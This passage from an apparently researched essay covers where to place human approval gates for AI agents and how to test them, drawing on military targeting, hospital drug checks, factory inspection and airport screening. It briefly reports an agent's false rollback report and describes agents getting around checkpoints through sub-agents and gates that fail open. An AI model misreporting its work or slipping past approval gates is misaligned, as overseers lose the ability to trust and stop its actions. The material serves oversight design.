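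Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This may well be right, and it is consistent with what the officials said, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform.

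The two explanations mostly concern different stages. The first covers how the error arose, and the evidence for it is good because the outdated entry was already years old when the war began. The second covers why nobody caught the error, and the evidence for it is weaker because it depends on anonymous descriptions of what users expected. Some evidence also counts against blaming speed alone. Analysts had years to correct the entry, without any pressure from Maven, and didn't. And if CNN's sources are right, the last chance to catch the error was lost because commanders overrode an automated warning, which is nearly the opposite of trusting software too much.

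Still, a slower process would have had a better chance of catching the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. If staff had needed hours for each target, they would probably have struck fewer on the first day, and someone might have checked this one against a map.

### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts get more information from public sources, and the rules for refreshing planned targets before authorization are stricter. A person familiar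 with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

The public sources are probably the most useful change, because they don't depend on the old database. Software that only rereads the same record can find contradictions in it, but a consistent record can still be nine years out of date. Maven also can't correct the official database, so an analyst who finds an error has to get someone else to fix it there. Otherwise the next user may inherit the error, which is close to what happened with the note from 2019.

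The changes may also increase reliance on Maven. Users who expected it to flag outdated records in February were wrong, but now they have a reason to expect this. Suppose the software catches 80 percent of outdated entries, and analysts who check independently catch 30 percent of the rest. Together they catch 86 percent. If the analysts stop checking entries the software hasn't flagged, the figure falls to 80 percent. Analysts alone would catch only 30 percent, so the upgrade would be worthwhile even with some complacency.

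### How hospitals catch a prescriber's mistake

Hospitals have measured how often later staff catch earlier errors. Two 1995 papers report on the same research at two Boston teaching hospitals. *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates and colleagues) counted drug injuries and near misses over six months in 11 wards. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues) traced the preventable ones to 334 errors and recorded the stage at which each occurred. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

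| Stage of the error | Share of all errors | Intercepted | Share of errors that reached patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 39% | 48% | 28% |
| Transcription | 12% | 33% | 11% |
| Dispensing | 11% | 34% | 10% |
| Administration | 38% | 2% | 51% |

Doctors' ordering errors and nurses' administration errors were about equally common, but colleagues caught nearly half of the ordering errors and almost none of the administration errors. As a result, about half of the errors that reached patients were administration errors.

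Nurses made most of the interceptions, and pharmacists made most of the others. Both can recognize a bad order because they bring knowledge that the prescriber didn't supply. An order for ten grams of vancomycin looks wrong to any pharmacist, since a normal dose is one or two. The pharmacist can also look up the patient's allergies and kidney tests, and the nurse can see the patient. A commander approving a target has no such advantage, because coordinates don't show whether a building is a school or a barracks.

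Pharmacists and nurses can also act on what they notice. There is usually time before the first dose for a pharmacist to hold the drug and phone the doctor, and a nurse can decline to give it. A pharmacist who works only from the chart would still fail to catch a dose based on a wrong but plausible weight, though a nurse at the bedside might notice that the weight is wrong.

An error at the bedside leaves little opportunity for a later approver to catch it. If a nurse picks up the wrong vial or walks to the wrong bed, the injection may follow within seconds, and nobody can intervene unless a colleague is watching or the patient objects.

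The 2 percent figure probably understates how many bedside errors people caught. The researchers found errors by reading charts and asking staff, and a nurse who picked up the wrong vial and put it back had little reason to mention it. The study also predates electronic prescribing in most hospitals, so today's rates will differ. But the gap between 48 and 2 percent is so large that under-reporting is unlikely to explain all of it.

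Half of the ordering errors were caught, but the rest still caused injuries. Bates and colleagues traced 56 percent of the preventable injuries to ordering and 34 percent to administration, although more administration errors got through. One possible reason is that staff may follow a wrong order for days, whereas a nurse usually picks up the wrong vial only once.

Bar codes add a later check at the bedside. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares them with the order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, observed 14,041 doses at one hospital. Errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5 percent of doses on wards without the system and 6.8 percent on wards with it. The scan is useful because the wristband and label identify the patient and the drug without relying on the nurse's memory.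 It can't catch a mistake in the order itself, because the software uses the order as the standard for comparison.

### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals also ask a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the order and compares it with the syringe, without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by saying "this is 50 milligrams, right?"

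Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of them. Only 36 of those doses, or 1 percent, got an independent check, while 92.5 percent got a primed one. The other 6.5 percent got an incomplete check or none.

Where the rules required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that did not. The estimated odds of an error were 11 percent lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the 3,332 required checks that nurses completed would have taken about 355 hours.

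The study is good evidence that a primed check adds little, at least on these wards. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 cases are far too few to measure an error rate. Where a double check was optional, doses that got one had 29 percent lower odds of an error. Nurses may ask for help when something seems odd, which is when a second person is more useful. More careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the check itself may have reduced errors by less than it seems.

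A small trial offers some evidence that a second nurse can help. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. With a single check, 54 percent noticed a wrong vial, and with a double check all of them did. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9 and 33 percent, although that difference could be due to chance. The nurses could spot the wrong vial by reading its label, but to notice the wrong dose, someone had to redo the calculation.

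### What a late approver needs

A late approver can be expected to catch an early error only if they have independent information, enough time to use it and the power to stop the action. The pharmacist with the ten-gram order has all three. The second nurse in a primed check has time and can object, but lacks independent information because they have already heard the answer.

In Minab, different people seem to have had the information about the site and the power to stop the strike. The analyst had seen the changes at the site in 2019, but couldn't stop a strike ordered seven years later. The commanders could stop it, but as far as anyone has reported, they had only a warning that the file was old. Another day would have helped little unless someone had used it to look at the site. Passing on the analyst's note might have been enough even at the pace of that day, because the commanders could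 have read the word "school" in seconds.

The test has an exception when a file contradicts itself, such as when a command exceeds the limit in its own plan. A careful approver can spot that without outside evidence. The approver can also refuse a proposal because the evidence is too old or too thin, without knowing whether the proposal is wrong. That would have been the sensible response to the warnings about the target list, although refusing every such proposal would stop many sound ones.

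Even when all three conditions are met, a late approver may still miss the error, as the students with the life-support aid showed. An organization can therefore use the conditions to identify when late approval is likely to be useless, but not to predict how well it will work when they are met.

### An approver who sees only the agent's summary

The agent described earlier, which removes duplicate customer records, mistakes blank email addresses for matching ones. Before making the deletion permanent, it asks the developer for approval with a short summary saying that it found the duplicates by email address, kept the newest copy of each and made a backup. It would write much the same summary if it had handled the blanks correctly, so the developer can learn almost nothing about the error from the summary, however carefully they read it.

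Evidence is useful to an approver to the extent that it would look different if the work were wrong. Suppose 5 percent of database clean-ups are wrong, and the summary the developer reads looks fine after 95 percent of the correct ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A summary that looks fine then lowers the chance of an error only from 5 percent to about 4.7 percent. If the developer instead counts the affected records directly in the database, and the count looks normal after 95 percent of the correct clean-ups but only 10 percent of the wrong ones, a normal count lowers the chance of an error to about 0.6 percent.

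A longer explanation from the agent may only give the developer the same misunderstanding in more detail. A second nurse who is told the first nurse's result before checking it can be misled in a similar way. Jason Lemkin couldn't have found out that the Replit agent's report about the rollback was false by reading it more closely.

An automatic log is better than a summary because the agent can't leave out a command it ran. But the agent still chose which commands to run. If it counted only customers with email addresses, the log will accurately record a number that looks reassuring but describes the wrong group.

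Time is less of a problem for the developer than for the commander, because the agent will wait. But reconstructing an hour of the agent's work from the log might take half an hour, and a developer running three other sessions may not spend that long on it. The developer may also lack the power to undo an earlier error. If the agent has already emailed the customers to say that their duplicate accounts are closed, the developer can save the records by refusing the final deletion but can't recall the emails.

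## Where to place approval gates for AI agents and what to show the approver

In the last example, an approval gate before the agent sent the emails would have let the developer stop them. A team can look for places that need a gate before the agent starts work.

It begins by listing the errors that could do real damage and where each could enter, and then marks every irreversible action. For each possible gate before those actions, it asks what the approver could find out there without relying on the agent. Finally, it estimates each gate's value with the formula from the first section and spends people's time where an hour prevents the most loss. Applied to the customer database, everything except the final estimate might look like this:

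| Possible error | Where it enters | Last chance to prevent the harm | What could reveal it | Suitable gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting duplicates that the company must keep for tax reasons | Plan | Before the deletion becomes permanent | Someone who knows the company's record-keeping rules | Approval of the plan |
| Treating blank email addresses as matching | Command | Before the deletion becomes permanent | A count taken directly from the database | Approval of the deletion |
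| Wrongly telling customers that their accounts are closed | A step missing from the plan | Before the emails go out | The text and the list of recipients | Approval of the emails |
| Misnaming a column in the final report | Report | Any time | The report | Review afterwards |

The first two errors both cause harm when the deletion becomes permanent, but they need different gates, because the developer can't tell from a count of records which ones the tax authorities might ask for. If no approver could recognize an error in time, another gate won't help, and the team has to change the task, perhaps by denying the agent access to the email system.

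Much of the published advice focuses on how easily someone can undo an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and potential damage. Deny rules block some actions, allow rules let others through, and a person decides the rest. Unforeseen actions therefore go to a person, which seems the right default.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing with similar rules. In its "approve" mode, the agent can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. It also has to ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

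Teams can easily put an action in the wrong category. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts sending an email in a middle tier, where the agent acts and the user can undo the action afterwards. But users can't reliably undo an email, so sending one belongs in the guide's top tier, with deleting data and sending money, unless the software delays each message.

### Where factories inspect

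Engineers have studied a similar problem, where to inspect items on a production line, since the 1960s. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) describes the basic trade-off. Inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low, but scrapping a finished product is expensive. Inspecting at earlier stages raises inspection costs but lets the factory scrap a faulty item before spending more on it.

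Tang and Tang (1996), in *When to Inspect!*, recommend inspecting after steps that are likely to produce faulty items, and before steps that are costly, that would cover up a fault, that a faulty item could jam, or that assemble parts in a way that makes rework expensive. Sometimes a later inspection isn't practical. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, gives the example of a circuit board already inside a laptop.

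Suppose 4 percent of items are faulty, the next step costs $50 an item, and a perfectly accurate inspection costs $1. Inspecting first saves an average of $2 of wasted work per item, twice the cost of the inspection. If the step would also ruin repairable faulty items worth $100 each, the average saving rises to $6. The value formula also applies to an agent, where the step might be a large computing job or a permanent deletion.

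In the classic inspection models, the best plan also tends to be all-or-nothing. Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) proved that the cheapest plan is one of a fairly small set of extreme options. White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* showed that, under certain conditions, the best plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. A team that applied these results would choose a few gates, check everything that reached them, and check nothing elsewhere.

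These results depend on assumptions that fit machines better than people approving an agent's actions. More than half of the 58 models in Mandroli and colleagues' survey assume that inspectors never make mistakes, and most of the others assume known error rates. Many also assume that the share of faulty items is known. A team using a new agent rarely knows what share of its actions are faulty, and its approvers may miss more errors when they have more to check. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, also note that long inspection times strain an inspection system's capacity and may increase its errors.

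Some models relax these assumptions. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) allows for imperfect inspection and finds that the best policy doesn't always have a single cutoff between inspecting and not inspecting. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) includes inspectors whose error rates vary unpredictably. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) adds the load that inspection and repair place on a factory, which the all-or-none models leave out. That load is important for approval gates because reviewers' time is usually the scarcest resource.

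### An invented example with 10 hours of reviewer time

Suppose a team's agents carry out 200 tasks a week, each with one plan and 50 tool calls (individual actions such as running a command or sending a message). Four of the 200 plans are bad, and 4 of the 10,000 calls are harmful for reasons unrelated to the plan. Reviewers have a combined 10 hours a week. All the figures, including the catch rates, are hypothetical, although the 5 percent catch rate is roughly what Anthropic's testers achieved after 50 or more prompts.

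| How reviewers spend the 10 hours | Time for each item | Catch rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 3.6 seconds | 5% of 4 | 0.2 |
| Every plan | 3 minutes | 50% of 4 | 2.0 |
| 100 calls flagged by software, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones | 6 minutes | 70% of 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 hours on plans and 5 on flagged calls | 1.5 minutes per plan, 3 minutes per call | 40% of 4 plus 60% of 3 | 3.4 |

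Written rules or a classifier like the one in auto mode could flag the calls. Splitting the time between plans and flagged calls works best because of diminishing returns. Moving five hours from plans to flagged calls lets another 0.4 bad plans through but stops 1.8 harmful calls. If catch rates rose in proportion to time, the split would stop only 2.05 errors, and spending all 10 hours on the flagged calls would be best, as in an all-or-none model.

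The ranking changes with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Every call | Every plan | Flagged calls | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| The software flags only 1 of the 4 harmful calls | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Reviewers catch 10% of bad plans, or 8% in half the time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The software flags 1,000 calls, and reviewers catch 20% of the harmful ones, or 10% in half the time | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
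| A harmful call does ten times the damage of a bad plan (damage prevented, in bad plans) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Reviewers may catch few flawed plans, since few people fixed the flawed currency plan in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment. The catch rate for flagged calls is just as uncertain, because filtering didn't raise it in Yan's experiment. If reviewers caught 13.6 percent of the harmful flagged calls, like Anthropic's testers, the split would stop about 2.0 errors, no more than reviewing plans alone.

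Checking only flagged calls is best when a harmful call does more than about five times the damage of a bad plan, and checking only plans is best when a bad plan does more than 4.5 times the damage of a harmful call. Reviewing every call is never the best option. To match the original split, reviewers checking every call would have to catch 85 percent of the harmful ones at 3.6 seconds per call.

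The example leaves out wrongful rejections. If reviewers refused a tenth of the 97 harmless flagged calls and each refusal took half an hour to sort out, this would add about five hours of work a week. A team can include that time in a spreadsheet and compare every combination of gates. Shetwan and colleagues found that comparing every combination becomes impractical with more than about 18 production stages, but five possible gates give only 32 combinations.

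### What one request should show

Suppose the agent asks to run the deletion that treats blank addresses as matching. The developer might see either of these invented requests:

| Part of the request | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Remove duplicate customers" | The exact command and the database it will run on |
| Effect | "Cleans up the customer table" | Deletes 4,000 of 60,000 records, 3,800 of which have no email address |
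| Evidence | The agent's statement that it checked the matches | A count taken by the harness, and ten affected records chosen at random |
| Recovery | "Backup available" | The age of the backup, the date of its last test, and what restoring it would lose |
| Choices | Approve or cancel | Approve, lower the limit, hide the records instead, or pass the request to a colleague |
| Validity | Not stated | This command only, within 30 minutes, for at most 4,000 records |

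A developer reading the better version would probably notice the 3,800 records without an address, but one reading the weak version couldn't. The harness should get the count from a query the team wrote, because a query written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends showing the agent's reasoning. This can help an approver understand an unfamiliar command, but a system's explanations of its own advice have generally not helped people spot its errors. It is probably better to put the reasoning below the evidence, or to show it only when the approver asks.

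Approvers need a useful alternative to saying yes. If the only other choice is to abandon the task, an approver who wants it finished has a strong reason to approve. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets an approver edit a proposed tool call as well as approve or reject it. Because people can introduce errors when they edit, the software should treat an edited call as a new request and recalculate its effects.

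An approval should apply only to the action shown on the screen. The harness can enforce this by storing the approved command, its target and its limits, and checking the actual command against them just before it runs. If the command has changed or would now exceed a limit, for example by deleting 4,300 records because a colleague has imported customers, the approval is void and the agent has to ask again. A limit works better than an exact count, which a single new customer could change. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes recording who gave each approval, what it covered and which version of the policy applied, so that investigators can later tell whether an action was within its approval.

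Approvals should also expire. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that current products have no principled way to narrow it again. By the end of a long session, an agent may still have permissions the user granted for a task it finished hours ago.

If nobody answers an approval request, the action shouldn't run. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ends or holds a request that times out. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also allows a "safe default", which is reasonable if the default is to hide the records rather than delete them. The agent can do other work while it waits. But waiting is sometimes more dangerous than acting, such as when an agent finds that someone has stolen a password and asks to lock the account. The team should write a rule for such cases in advance, so that the outcome doesn't depend on whether an approver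 is available.

Grouping approval requests saves the approver's attention. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests showing five file changes together instead of asking five times. Like a plan, a group can also reveal a dangerous combination of steps. But if one of 30 grouped commands deletes data, a single click approves it with the rest. Irreversible actions should therefore get separate requests, and the approver should see the total effect of any group.

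Finally, the approver needs the power to refuse and enough time to review. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the action can still go ahead after a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. *A Unified Policy Architecture* likewise separates an agent's ability to start an operation from an organization's authority to permit it. For the most serious actions, it would also be sensible to choose an approver who isn't waiting for the task to be finished. Approvers also need time set aside for reviews, because spending three minutes on each of 100 flagged calls takes five hours, and someone who has to fit those hours around other work will probably start skimming.

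### Long runs

A small error rate at each step makes an error likely over many steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct. The chance that every step is correct is only about 37 percent. With a check every 25 steps, there is a 22 percent chance of at least one error before the first check, and much less later work would depend on that error than if the only check came at the end.

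Emadi also proves that the information the final outcome contains about a step falls exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. If each later step preserves 85 percent of the information, about 20 percent is left after ten steps and 4 percent after twenty. If every step loses the same share, the best schedule spaces checkpoints evenly. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closer together where information is lost fastest.

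This result concerns tracing failures to their causes across many runs, not approving actions. It is a good reason to save and test intermediate results throughout a long run, but a weaker reason to interrupt a person every 25 steps, because irreversible actions don't happen at regular intervals. A check is more useful just before the agent does something that would hide an error, such as merging two customer tables. This is Tang and Tang's rule about steps that cover up a fault.

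How often to check also depends on what takes up the reviewer's time. In some of Raviv's simulated production lines, an inspection took longer if it covered more steps. As inspections in those lines became slower, the best plan used more of them, each covering fewer steps. In lines where inspection time didn't depend on the number of steps, the best plan eventually used fewer inspections as they became slower. Frequent checks therefore suit a reviewer who spends most of the time reading new work, while fewer, longer checks suit one who spends most of it remembering what the task was about.

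### Several agents and sub-agents

When one person supervises several agents, the number of agents should depend on how many requests that person can examine. A reviewer who has two hours a day and spends three minutes on each request can handle 40 requests a day. If each agent makes five requests a day, the reviewer can supervise eight agents. With twelve agents, requests either pile up or get two minutes each. The reviewer should see the riskiest requests first, rather than the oldest.

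Limits have to apply to the agents' combined actions. Ten agents with permission to delete 300 records each could delete 3,000, although nobody approved that total. One agent can also invalidate the approval given to another, for example by changing the table after the developer has seen the count. The check just before execution should catch this if it uses the current data.

The software that coordinates the agents sometimes wrongly marks one as crashed and gives its task to another. Both agents may then send the approved email. Jarmak's solution is to give the task a new number each time it is reassigned and have the system that receives the action reject any request with an old number. This works even if the first agent is not notified that it has been replaced.

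An agent can also delegate parts of its task to sub-agents that the user never sees. One sub-agent might read the customer files and another might send the email, so that neither appears to do anything forbidden. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes describing an application as a network of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. Software outside the agents controls how they interact and how the network may change, so the limits don't depend on the agents to enforce them. This should make it harder for an agent to avoid a checkpoint by passing the work to another agent.

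A few rules seem to follow. A sub-agent should get no more permission than its parent has, and usually much less. If the developer has approved 300 deletions, three sub-agents must share those 300. The parent shouldn't be able to approve a sub-agent's request in the developer's place. When a sub-agent's request reaches the developer, the developer should see the original instruction beside the exact action requested, because each agent in the chain may have summarized the task a little differently.

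### Which recommendations have experimental support

The advice not to make people approve every call has the best experimental support, which comes from Anthropic's tester study. One task in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment gives some support for checking actions as well as plans. The case for showing approvers evidence from outside the agent comes mostly from hospitals and from the arithmetic of what a summary can reveal, so it is plausible for software but not well tested there.

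The rest of the advice, including that on timeouts, grouping, expiry and sub-agents, is mainly judgment. Some of it hardly needs an experiment, such as the rule that an approval for 300 deletions shouldn't cover 4,000. But only testing can show how large a group of actions people can review carefully, or whether a third option makes them more willing to refuse. Wang and colleagues argue that human involvement in agent security is under-studied and that developers lack evidence-based guidance on designing it.

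Research on factory inspection gives a reason not to trust intuitive rules for placing checks too much. *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (Peters and Williams, 1984) examined five such rules that nobody had tested individually. For several of them, the condition that was supposed to make the rule work had no association with how well it performed.

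## How to test whether an approval gate works

A team should test its own approval gates, because even sensible rules for placing them can fail. The team can start with the approval log, but the log only records which requests people approved or rejected, not how many of the approved requests were harmful.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful approver refuses 18 of them, along with 12 sound ones. A careless approver refuses 30 requests at random and will probably catch at most one harmful request. Both logs show that 97 percent of requests were approved. Later incidents reveal a miss only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the request.

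Jarmak points out that a log can also mislead by leaving things out. If it records only the actions that ran, it omits every proposal that someone rejected or abandoned. A reviewer who corrects the time window of every database query before approving it has an approval rate of 100 percent, even though the agent got every query wrong.

Signs of reviewer effort aren't much better evidence that a gate works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect without any visible failure. Participants often missed those defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks and some misread evidence of the defect, so a log of their activity could easily have made them look diligent.

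Speed and confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that helped users find agents' errors faster and made users more confident, but had no meaningful effect on users' accuracy.

### Checking that a refusal stops the action

Before measuring people's judgment, a team should check that a refusal stops the action. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make. Nothing in it was supposed to run without a person's approval, but an audit found ways around it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, which engineers call "failing open". Some commands ran without the validation the gate was meant to enforce.

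Another of Jarmak's systems was supposed to keep an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the bug, but the rule stopped working whenever a particular program was missing. Two cases from one engineer can't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to look for them.

Jarmak recommends making each part of the gate fail in turn and trying every decision an approver could make. For the agent that deletes duplicate customer records, the audit might include these tests:

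| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rejects the deletion, then has the agent try it through a script, another tool and a sub-agent | No records change |
| Approves the deletion, then changes the table or raises the limit | The agent has to ask again |
| Approves the deletion, then waits until the approval expires | The command doesn't run |
| Shuts down the approval service or removes a program it needs | The command doesn't run |
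| Cancels while the request is still in the queue | The command doesn't run |

The tester should check the database directly, since the agent's report could be wrong. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that control is effective. The test should run on an isolated copy of the system, because if the gate fails on the live database, the agent could destroy real records.

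This audit needs little statistical analysis because the gate fails if there is even one way around it. However, faults that depend on timing may appear only after many attempts.

### Planting errors that people can safely miss

Once the gate works mechanically, seeded errors can measure how well people use it. A seeded error must be harmless even if the approver accepts it. Anthropic managed this in its tester study by changing only the text of the prompt. In everyday work, the harness could hold back the agent's real request, show the seeded one, discard it after the decision and then show the real one. If the approver refuses the seeded request, the harness shouldn't pass that refusal to the agent, which might change course for no reason.

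If the team changes only the text, an approver who sensibly counts the affected records may find that the fake command matches nothing in the database. To test a gate that gives approvers evidence, the team needs a copy of the database in which the fake command would delete the wrong customers' records.

Seeded errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes. Past incidents and requests that people rightly refused are good sources. A command that deletes duplicate records but treats blank email addresses as matching is a better test than one that erases a whole disk, which almost any developer would notice. The errors should also enter at different stages, for example as a wrong assumption in the plan, a wrong value in a command and a wrong total in the final report.

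The seeded errors also need to be rare. If one request in five is bad, approvers will probably look harder than they normally do. One in 100 is more realistic, although any seeding makes errors somewhat more common.

To measure any decline in reviewers' performance over a session, the team should have every reviewer complete the same number of requests, however fast they work, and place the errors at random points in the session. The team also needs ordinary requests that experts have judged sound, so that it can count wrongful rejections.

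### What airports have learned from fictional bombs

Airports have planted errors this way for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Airports use the fictional threats to measure the catch rate. The added images also make threats less rare, which should help screeners find real ones.

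Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analyzed nearly 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Threat image projection therefore seems good at distinguishing stronger screeners from weaker ones.

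The catch rate for projected threats is less reliable as an estimate of how many real threats screeners would catch. Screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. One reason may be that projected threats are sometimes too easy to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners inspected 600 projected images. About one image in six looked artificial, often because the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Looking artificial made threats easier to find, but raised the overall catch rate by only about 1 percentage point.

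The choice of bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple, uncluttered bags, the catch rate fell by about 10 points. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Likewise, a test that plants dangerous commands only in short, simple tasks will probably overestimate how many errors approvers catch in long ones.

Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied also found more of the fictional threats over the years. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognize the images. The airport had about 1,000 images in each library and replaced at least a tenth of them every year, so reviewers tested repeatedly on the same ten dangerous commands would start to recognize them much sooner. The data also contain no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

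Projection data can show how attention changes during a shift. The Swiss research center CASRA (2018) describes a study in which the catch rate began to fall after ten minutes of heavy work and then fell faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little was known about how performance changes over time.

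Testing is also useless if nobody collects the results or acts on them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that nearly 14 percent of American airports submitted no projection data in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said it had to switch projection off on some new machines for long periods because of software problems. GAO also told Congress that the TSA had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programs unreliable after an independent contractor ran its own tests. Defense Daily reported that inspectors later submitted nine security weaknesses that covert tests had uncovered since 2015, but the TSA's process for fixing them had formally resolved none by September 2018.

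### An experiment that isolates placement

Seeded errors can show how well one gate works, but comparing gates in different workplaces mixes the effect of placement with differences in the tasks and people. A better experiment would give every group the same tasks with the same seeded errors, in identical copies of the software, and assign reviewers to the groups at random:

| Group | What the reviewer decides on |
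|---|---|
| Plan approval | Each plan, before the agent starts |
| Action approval | Each action that could have a lasting effect |
| Review of results | The finished work |
| Machine check alone | Nothing |
| Machine plus person | Actions the machine flags, and a random sample of those it passes |

Every group with reviewers should get the same amount of reviewer time, perhaps two hours for 20 tasks. Otherwise, action approval might do best simply because reviewers spent the most time on it. The team should also run the tasks once with no gate, since agents sometimes correct their own mistakes and some seeded errors may do no harm.

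He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment on editing plans and checking actions came fairly close to this design, but it had no group for machine checks or later review. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that held the errors fixed. The team inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper and randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to work either with AI audit tools or without AI. With four people in each group, one unusually good reader could decide the result.

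The main measure should be how much harm reaches the end of the task, because a catch rate covers only the errors that reach a particular gate. Suppose a test seeds 30 errors, 10 in the plans and 20 in later actions. Plan approvers who catch six of the 10 have a catch rate of 60 percent, but 24 errors get through. Action approvers who can see all 30 and catch 12 have a lower catch rate, 40 percent, but only 18 errors get through.

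The team should also record wrongful rejections, any decline in review quality over a session and the time people spend on review. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

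The last measure is how many errors reviewers catch that the machine misses, which is why the final group reviews a random sample of passed actions. People who see only flagged requests can confirm or overturn the machine's blocks, so they can't add to the errors caught and may reduce them. If a machine flags 90 of 100 seeded errors and reviewers then approve 40 percent of those 90, the combined catch rate falls to 54 percent. These reviewers may still be worth having if they approve enough sound requests that the machine wrongly blocked.

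Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents has a similar limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, all chosen from the flagged ones.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If approvers catch all 59 seeded errors in a test, this shows with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such errors. If they missed 5 percent, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. If they miss one error during the test, it takes 93 seeded errors to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it takes 124. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 percent takes 299 seeded errors with no misses.

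When the catch rate *p* is not close to 0 or 1 and the number of errors *n* is large, the usual 95 percent interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053, which gives a range of about 11.5 to 15.7 percent. If they had caught 8 of 59, nearly the same share, a method suited to small samples would give about 7 to 25 percent. These ranges account only for chance variation, and not for any differences between the testers or commands in the test and those in ordinary work.

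Comparing placements takes more data. Each placement needs about 388 seeded errors for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50 and 60 percent, or about 97 if the rates are 40 and 60 percent.

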